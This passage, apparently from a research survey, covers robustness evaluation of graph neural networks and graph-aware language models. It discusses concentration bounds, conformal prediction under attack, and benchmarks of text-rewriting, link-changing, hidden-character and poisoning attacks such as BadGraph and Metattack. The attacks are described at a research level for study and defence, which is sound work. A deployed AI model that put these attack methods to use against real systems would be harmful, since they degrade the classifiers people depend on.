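In 2004, Janson published a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent samples. It uses a dependency graph, which has one point for each sample and joins samples that may depend on each other. Any two groups of samples with no connection between them must be independent. In the proof, Janson colours the samples so that no two connected ones have the same colour. The samples of each colour are then independent, so he can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each colour separately and combine the results.

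For $n$ results between 0 and 1, such as wrong and right predictions, the bound has this form in *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015):

$$\Pr\big[\text{average}-\text{expected average}\ge t\big]\ \le\ \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2n}{\chi}\right).$$

The colouring number $\chi$ is the fractional chromatic number, which lets a sample be partly one colour and partly another. It never exceeds the number of colours an ordinary colouring needs. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys results based on this inequality and notes that an ordinary colouring needs at most one more colour than the highest degree in the dependency graph.

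Dependence thus divides the sample size by $\chi$. For a one-sided confidence of 95%, setting the right side to 0.05 gives a margin of

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\chi\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 test nodes, the margin is 3.9 percentage points if the nodes are independent and 12.2 points if the colouring number is 10. If a model is right on 70% of the test nodes under attack, these margins support an expected robust accuracy of at least 66.1% and 57.8%, respectively.

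Dividing by 10 is not always too cautious. If the 1,000 nodes consisted of 100 groups of ten identical nodes, the colouring number would be 10, and the data would contain only 100 independent results.

For a GNN, $\chi$ can easily be much larger. If 100 test nodes have a neighbour in common, that neighbour's features affect all 100 predictions, so the nodes need 100 different colours and the margin grows to 39 points. In a real citation graph, no two papers are known to be independent. Connecting every pair always gives a valid dependency graph, but then $\chi=n$ and the margin is 122 points however many nodes there are.

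Such margins are often too pessimistic because the dependency graph shows which samples may depend on each other but not how strongly. Other methods use the strength of the dependence, but Zhang and Amini describe this strength as usually difficult to estimate.

An attack can also add dependence. If the attacker changes only features and attacks each node separately, the outcome at a node still depends only on its receptive field. If the attacker can add edges, the outcome may depend on any node in the graph. With a shared budget, it also depends on how much the attacker gains by attacking other nodes. The dependency graph may then connect all the outcomes to each other, in which case Janson's inequality no longer gives a useful bound.

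### What one graph can show

The 3.9-point margin can still be valid on a single graph if we ask only what fraction of that graph's unlabelled nodes withstand attack. Suppose an evaluator fixes a model, chooses 1,000 of these nodes at random, and attacks each one separately. Each node either withstands its attack or does not, so the test estimates a fixed fraction from a random sample, as an opinion poll does. Hoeffding's inequality also covers random draws without replacement, and the margin holds however the nodes depend on each other.

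The result then applies to the unlabelled nodes that the evaluator could have drawn, but not to another citation graph or to papers added to this graph next year. The polling argument also fails when the attacker has one budget for the whole test set, because whether a node withstands the attack then depends on which other nodes are in the set.

Papers on graph robustness often report an average and a spread over several random splits of one graph. This helps show whether a result depends on a lucky choice of training or test nodes. But the splits reuse the same nodes and links, and two random halves of a graph have half their nodes in common on average. If Cora happens to be unusually easy to defend, it will be easy to defend in every split. With thousands of splits, the standard error of the average would shrink almost to zero, even though all the results came from one graph.

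Testing on more splits of CiteSeer would measure GPRGNN's gain from adversarial training more precisely, but only tests on more graphs could show whether the gain holds for citation graphs in general.

### Bounds for nodes without an attacker

*Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris, 2025) uses Janson's inequality to prove a bound for GNNs that label nodes. It assumes that nodes from different graphs are independent and that nodes from the same graph may depend on each other in any way. The colouring number is then the largest number of training nodes from any one graph, so a hundred nodes from each of 1,000 graphs count as 1,000 samples instead of 100,000. Each of the usual citation benchmarks is a single graph, whose nodes together count as one sample, so the bound gives no guarantee for them.

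Vasileiou and colleagues trained on 120,000 nodes taken either from about 1,000 graphs or from roughly ten times as many. On one dataset, PATTERN, using more graphs reduced the gap between training and test loss from 0.62 to 0.10, and the test loss fell from 0.80 to 0.36. On another, CLUSTER, the gap fell from 1.55 to 0.06, but mostly because the training loss rose from 0.25 to 1.57. The test loss fell only from 1.80 to 1.51. Only PATTERN clearly supports the idea that taking the same number of nodes from more graphs produces a better model.

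Other bounds apply to a single graph. In the transductive setting, the nodes and their labels can be fixed, so that only the choice of which labels the model sees is random. The nodes need not be independent, for the same reason as in the polling argument. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) lists several such bounds. Many use transductive Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available networks could match random labels on random nodes. According to *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), such a bound for GCNs depends on the matrix that combines neighbours and on how that matrix interacts with the features. Vasileiou and colleagues also prove a transductive bound, but it requires that swapping one training node with one test node changes the predictions only slightly.

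These theorems bound ordinary error. Vasileiou and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that the loss is similar for similar inputs, with no attacker involved. So there are bounds on robust error for separate graphs and on ordinary error for nodes, but apparently no useful bound on robust error for nodes of one graph.

For evasion, one could try replacing each node's ordinary loss with its worst-case loss in a transductive bound, but would still have to work out how complex these worst-case losses are. The resulting bound would also cover a network that has memorised the clean graph, and such a network's robustness has no practical value. For poisoning, a limit on the effect of swapping two nodes does not cover an attacker who rewires many links.

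Nobody seems to have proved how links affect the amount of data that robust learning needs, either. A graph without links is a special case, so the lower bound from Schmidt and colleagues still holds for some graphs. Reliable links could reduce the amount needed. In the example with 10,000 features, averaging a labelled node with 24 neighbours of its own class would give the same result as averaging 25 labelled samples. But links between classes would distort that average, and an attacker might add more of them.

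### Prediction sets from exchangeable nodes

Some guarantees need only exchangeability, which means that reordering the samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable, but dependent samples can be too. Suppose someone draws papers at random, without replacement, from 60 on genetics and 40 on physics. Each draw changes the odds for the next, but every order of the same papers is equally likely.

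Conformal prediction uses this property to produce a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It needs calibration nodes whose labels were not used in training. For each node, it scores how badly each possible label fits the network's output. With 99 calibration nodes and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score among their correct labels. The prediction set for a test node contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

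If the scores are exchangeable, the score of the test node's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, although a poor network produces large prediction sets.

GNNs seem to break this condition in the transductive setting, because they train on the features of the test nodes. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) gives this as the reason its method does not apply there. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks*, proved that standard conformal prediction is still valid. The scores only have to be independent of how the held-out nodes are split between calibration and testing, which is true of ordinary GNNs. Once the graph, the labels and the training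 nodes are fixed, so is the set of scores, and the calibration scores are a simple random sample from it.

Tests on unaltered graphs agree with the theorem. *Residual Reweighted Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compared four methods with four kinds of GNN on Cora. The prediction sets included the correct label for 94.3% to 95.1% of nodes, with about 1.6 to 1.8 labels per set.

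Nodes that arrive later cause a different problem, because they change the scores of nearby calibration nodes. *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2024) recovers the guarantee for graphs whose nodes or edges are exchangeable, provided that calibration uses scores from the current graph. Real citation graphs may not be exchangeable, since papers arrive in chronological order and mostly cite older ones.

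The guarantee also holds only on average. *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs* (Giannakis, November 2026) found that similar average coverage can hide large differences in reliability between parts of a graph. A 90% guarantee for the whole graph could therefore be of little use to someone whose node is in an unreliable part. Giannakis's method adjusts the threshold using results from similar nodes, and it reduced these differences on seven node classification datasets.

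### Prediction sets under attack

If an attacker alters test nodes but not calibration nodes, the two groups are no longer exchangeable. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that the ordinary coverage guarantee then fails. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to attack conformal prediction on Cora-ML, in what they believe was the first attack of this kind to change edges when nodes arrive after training. EvA searched for edge changes that maximized the difference between the scores of test and calibration nodes. Coverage fell quickly as the attack budget grew, though more slowly for an adversarially trained GCN. With a different objective, EvA made the prediction sets larger and therefore less useful.

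*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) proves a coverage guarantee that still holds after limited changes to a test input. The method uses randomised smoothing to calculate an upper limit on how well each label fitted the input before the attack, and includes the label if that limit meets the threshold. The resulting set contains every label in the ordinary set for the unaltered input, so its coverage is at least as high. If the calibration data may have been altered, the method uses the most lenient threshold that the unaltered data could have given, assuming only allowed changes were made.

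On CIFAR-10, one false calibration label lowered ordinary coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two lowered it to 85.9%. The robust version kept coverage at about 90% in both cases, but the average set on clean data grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 for one false label and 1.62 for two. Zargarbashi and colleagues also computed robust sets for a GCN on Cora-ML with binary features. These sets were smaller than those from an earlier method that they had adapted to binary features.

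*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number of noisy copies per input to one by weakening an intermediate requirement. The weaker requirement lets a particular input lose its correct label under attack, as long as coverage is high enough on average. The noise must be random at prediction time, because an attacker who faces fixed noise can break the guarantee.

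The evasion theorem of Zargarbashi and colleagues assumes clean calibration data and one altered test input. On a graph, changing an edge near a test node can also change the scores of nearby calibration nodes, even if the network's weights stay fixed. Bounding every calibration score and the test score against the same changes to the graph might cover this case. Each smoothing bound already allows for changes anywhere in the graph, so the argument about which labels the prediction set contains should still work, but Zargarbashi and colleagues do not prove this extension.

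The sets might also become too large. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, sets protected against changes to the features of three calibration images contained 1.8 labels on average at the stronger of two attack levels. The average rose to 7.3 when the protection covered changes to all the calibration images.

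## Attacks on words and attacks on links in graphs whose nodes carry text

Comparisons between images and graphs leave many differences uncontrolled. A graph whose nodes contain text allows a closer comparison. In a citation graph, an attacker can rewrite a paper's text, as they could with an independent document, or change its citations, which exist only in relational data. The items and their labels are the same in both cases.

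### One benchmark for both attacks

Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, ran both kinds of attack on ten datasets: four citation graphs, a graph of Wikipedia articles called WikiCS, two social networks, and three graphs of products sold online. They compared three families of models. Ordinary GNNs and robust GNNs receive each text as a vector, usually from RoBERTa, a language model. The third family consists of large language models that also receive information about the graph:

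- SFT-neighbor is a language model fine-tuned to classify a node from a prompt with the node's own text and the texts of up to six neighbours.
- LLaGA uses a small network, called a projector, to turn vectors describing a node and its surroundings into input for a language model.
- GraphGPT also gives the language model graph vectors, and trains it on written instructions.

In the evasion attacks, the test nodes arrived after training. The attacker either changed 20% of the links, using a gradient attack computed on a GCN, or had the language model GPT-4o-mini rewrite the texts of 40% of the test nodes. The rewritten text had to avoid the node's own class and, where possible, the classes of its neighbours.

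The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight datasets that had both attacks.

| Model | No attack | Links changed | Texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.4 | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| GPRGNN | 78.5 | 72.3 | 56.8 |
| GNNGuard | 77.7 | 75.1 | 53.6 |
| LLaGA | 80.8 | 72.6 | 70.1 |
| SFT-neighbor | 82.2 | 79.1 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuned language model without neighbours | 79.8 | 79.8 | not tested |
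| SFT-auto, the proposed defence | 80.6 | 79.5 | 72.1 |

The table shows that the models rank very differently under the two attacks. The contrast is largest on WikiCS, where changing links lowered the GCN from 84.9% to 31.5% and SFT-neighbor only from 87.8% to 86.0%, while rewriting texts lowered the GCN to 73.3% and SFT-neighbor to 51.5%. The two attack budgets are not equivalent, so the table doesn't show whether words or links are the greater weakness in general.

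If each document were classified separately, rewriting 40% of them could affect only the predictions for those 40%, and the classifier would keep about 60% of its original accuracy even if it misclassified every rewritten document. For SFT-neighbor, that would be 52.7% on WikiCS and 45.7% on CiteSeer. Its measured accuracies were 51.5% and 43.8%, so the neighbours' texts hardly helped. The GCN lost less than seven points on Cora with the same share of texts rewritten, because the links let it recover the original label for most of the rewritten papers.

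### Robustness to one attack at the expense of the other

SFT-neighbor and GNNGuard seem to withstand changed links largely because they rely little on links. With 20% of the links changed, SFT-neighbor was less accurate on seven of the ten datasets than the same language model trained without neighbours. GNNGuard, the defence that drops dissimilar neighbours, had exactly the same accuracy before and after the link attack on five datasets. This suggests that it had already discarded nearly all the links. On the photography and computer product datasets, where links are more useful, its accuracy fell from about 83% to 63%.

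Lei and colleagues attribute GNNGuard's good results to better text vectors, which make it easier to tell links within a class from links between classes. That would help a filter choose which links to keep, but it doesn't explain why accuracy is identical on a graph with a fifth of its links changed.

Adding such a filter to LLaGA gives more direct evidence of a trade-off, because the rest of the model stays the same. On Cora, the filter raised LLaGA's accuracy under the link attack from 75.2% to 81.9%, but lowered it under the text attack from 81.7% to 52.2%. The same happened on CiteSeer and WikiCS.

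A simple model shows why. Suppose a classifier gives weight $w$ to a node's own text and $1-w$ to the average of its neighbours, and all the evidence is $+1$ for the correct class. If the attacker changes the text to $-1$, the total is

$$-w+(1-w)=1-2w,$$

which is positive only if $w<0.5$. If the attacker instead changes a share $q$ of the neighbours to $-1$, the total is $1-2q(1-w)$. With $w=0.8$, the classifier withstands the loss of every neighbour but not a rewritten text. With $w=0.2$, it withstands a rewritten text but fails once more than 62.5% of the neighbours have changed.

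A weight of 0.4 withstands either a rewritten text or changes to as many as 83% of the neighbours. One kind of robustness therefore need not rule out the other, but nothing in ordinary training favours this weight. It also fails when an attacker both rewrites the text and changes half the neighbours, which brings the total to $-0.4$.

The GCN's resistance to text attacks has limits too. Lei and colleagues also tried TextFooler, which replaces individual words while trying to preserve the meaning. They chose the replacements to fool a GCN that used text vectors from MiniLM, another language model. On Cora, that GCN's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 57.3%, compared with 80.0% when GPT-4o-mini rewrote whole texts. A GCN with RoBERTa vectors was still 87.4% accurate on the same altered texts. An attacker who knows the text encoder can therefore do far more damage than the main results suggest, and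 with smaller changes.

Rewriting a node's text to fit another class can change the correct label, as changing its links can. The benchmark still counts any answer other than the original label as an error.

### Detecting which evidence has changed

SFT-auto tries to avoid a fixed compromise by working out whether the text or the links are unreliable. The language model trains on three kinds of example:

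1. Ordinary nodes with their own text and their neighbours' texts.
2. Nodes whose text has been swapped for one from another class, with "text attacked" as the correct answer.
3. Nodes with their own text removed, so that the model has to classify them from their neighbours.

At test time, the model can output either a class or "text attacked". A separate check flags a node's links if at least half of its neighbours have text vectors whose cosine similarity to the node's own is below 0.5. If the text looks altered, the model ignores it and classifies the node from its neighbours. If only the links look altered, it keeps the text and drops dissimilar neighbours. In both cases, it also drops neighbours whose texts look altered when it classifies them from their own text. Training needs at most 1.3 times as many examples as SFT-neighbor, and flagged nodes need a second pass through the model.

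When texts were rewritten, SFT-auto was on average 9.4 points more accurate than SFT-neighbor and about as accurate as a GCN. Most of the gain came from a few datasets. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 77.8% on WikiCS and from 43.8% to 65.4% on CiteSeer, but only from 75.7% to 76.8% on Cora. Under the link attack, SFT-auto was about as accurate as SFT-neighbor. On unaltered data, it was 1.6 points less accurate on average and five points less accurate on Cora.

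The language model's ability to process text helps the system detect altered texts. When Lei and colleagues replaced the model with a GCN, the system became much worse at detecting them.

The test favours SFT-auto in some ways. SFT-auto's second kind of training example closely resembles the text attack, and its prompt instructs the model to treat a text as suspect if its class differs from that of most neighbours. The attack is designed to avoid the neighbours' classes, so its texts stand out. An attacker who chose a class already present among the neighbours might be harder to detect.

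Nobody has reported an attack designed against SFT-auto. Lei and colleagues designed one against GNNGuard. That attack considered only pairs of nodes whose similarity was above a chosen threshold, and it did the most damage when this threshold was close to GNNGuard's own. SFT-auto may have the same weakness because it uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. An attacker could also change the text and the links together, leaving the model with no reliable evidence.

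### Corrupted training data

For poisoning, Lei and colleagues used the transductive setting, with 10% of the nodes for training. The attacker either rewrote the texts of 80% of the training nodes or changed 30% of the links. The link attack removed links within classes and added links between them, with a preference for links at training nodes. Averaged over seven datasets, the models lost this many percentage points of accuracy:

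| Model | Training texts rewritten | Links changed |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| APPNP | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| SFT-neighbor | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| LLaGA | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| GraphGPT | 14.0 | 4.3 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that language models trained on graphs are especially vulnerable to corrupted training data. The averages clearly support this for attacks on text. On CiteSeer, SFT-neighbor fell from 72.0% to 46.4%, while the GCN fell from 74.0% to 68.7%. Under attacks on links, however, all three language models lost less than the GCN, though more than APPNP.

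The results on text probably differ because a rewritten training document keeps its old label, so a model that relies on the document's words learns from a mislabelled example. A GCN combines the document with its neighbours, whose texts are mostly intact because the attacker altered only 8% of the texts in the graph. GNNGuard loses this protection when it drops dissimilar neighbours, and its accuracy on CiteSeer fell to 18%, close to random guessing among six classes.

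Some of the link results are harder to interpret. EvenNet, a GNN that combines information only from nodes an even number of steps away, improved from 67.1% to 81.1% on the Instagram graph after the attack. That graph has two classes, so if the attacker links nodes because their classes differ, two nodes connected by a path of two new links have the same class. EvenNet can use this pattern, so the attack may have made the task easier.

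### Attacks aimed at graph-aware language models

Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, examined LLaGA and GraphPrompter, which passes graph information through a GNN and a projector. Both systems keep the language model fixed and train only the parts that feed it graph information. The attacker could change 10% of the links.

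Metattack, originally a poisoning attack on GNNs, lowered LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 89% to 79% when the projector was retrained on the altered graph. The same kind of attack after training lowered accuracy to 44%. The drop to 79% agrees with the benchmark's finding that poisoned links do only moderate damage to language models. The 44% is much lower than LLaGA's 75.2% in the benchmark, even though the attacker there could change twice as many links.

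One possible explanation is that the two studies used different templates to describe the graph to LLaGA. Olatunji and colleagues used one that arranges each node's neighbours in a tree with a fixed number of places and fills empty places with placeholders. With this template, changing the links alters both which nodes fill the tree and the numbers that describe their positions.

The placeholders also create a new weakness, because an attacker can fill them with well-connected nodes from elsewhere in the graph. Doing this after training lowered accuracy to 30% on Cora and 24% on CiteSeer, but accuracy on the much larger PubMed graph was still 76%.

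Their text attacks don't change a node's correct label, because a person sees the same text before and after. One replaces characters with others that look alike. The other uses hidden control characters to store letters in a different order from the one displayed. On CiteSeer, reordering up to about 10% of the text lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 71% to 20% and GraphPrompter's from 70% to 27%. The same attack during training lowered their accuracy to 46% and 39%, so poisoned text again did more damage than poisoned links.

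An attack that changed both text and links after training reduced LLaGA's accuracy on PubMed to 12%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. The model may often have given an answer that was not one of the classes.

Olatunji and colleagues propose a defence, GaLGuard, in which another language model repairs suspicious text before a filter removes links between dissimilar nodes. GaLGuard recovered some accuracy under Metattack, but Metattack changes only links, so this result provides little evidence of how well the text repair works.

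*TrustGLM* (2025) found a similar trade-off in other graph-aware language models. Those that relied more on text were generally easier to mislead with altered text than those that made more use of the graph.

Work from 2026 has concentrated on changing words and links together. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the attacker. Its method, BadGraph, replaces the target node's link to its most relevant neighbour with a link to a very dissimilar node. It also rewrites the target's text to include a keyword from that node, so the words and the new link both suggest the same wrong class. The attacker needs no access to the model under attack. BadGraph misled both GNNs and language models, lowering accuracy by up to 76.3%.

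Combining text and link attacks also seems to matter for GNNs that get their features from language models. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* reports that text attacks alone were relatively weak, because the GNN often compensated for them. Rewriting sentences and changing links was generally the most effective combination. There were exceptions, and one model, TAPE, sometimes became more accurate when the attacker altered text as well as links.

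### Databases with several linked tables

In a database with several tables, a foreign key links a row in one table to a row in another, as when an order contains the number of the customer who placed it. Researchers can treat rows as nodes and foreign keys as edges, and *RelBench v2* describes both GNNs and transformers that learn from several tables this way. Few researchers have tested such models against deliberate attacks, and the closest robustness tests involve no attacker.

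*KumoRFM-2* (2026) introduces a pretrained model for relational databases and reports that the model maintained its performance as its developers removed more and more foreign keys at random. This result is relevant to incomplete data, but it is little evidence of robustness to an attacker. Random changes also did little harm to early classifiers of linked items, even though deliberately chosen changes could defeat them.

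*When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) shows that such a test can also be misread when a model is stable because it has learned to make little use of the links. Shuffling the foreign keys, so that rows pointed to the wrong partners, raised the prediction loss of one pretrained model by 83.6%. For three others, which differed in their training data and had learned to make little use of the links, the loss rose by only 3.4% to 6.1%, close to the 4.9% rise for an untrained network with the same architecture.

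Deliberate attacks on models of single tables are easier to find. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests pretrained models that read labelled example rows whenever they classify a new row. Even if the rows are independent, an attacker who changes one example can affect many predictions. Planting artificial rows with a hidden trigger could be highly effective, but choosing an unhelpful set of real, correctly labelled rows caused no systematic loss of accuracy. With linked tables, an attacker might also influence a prediction by changing rows in other tables or the keys that connect the tables.
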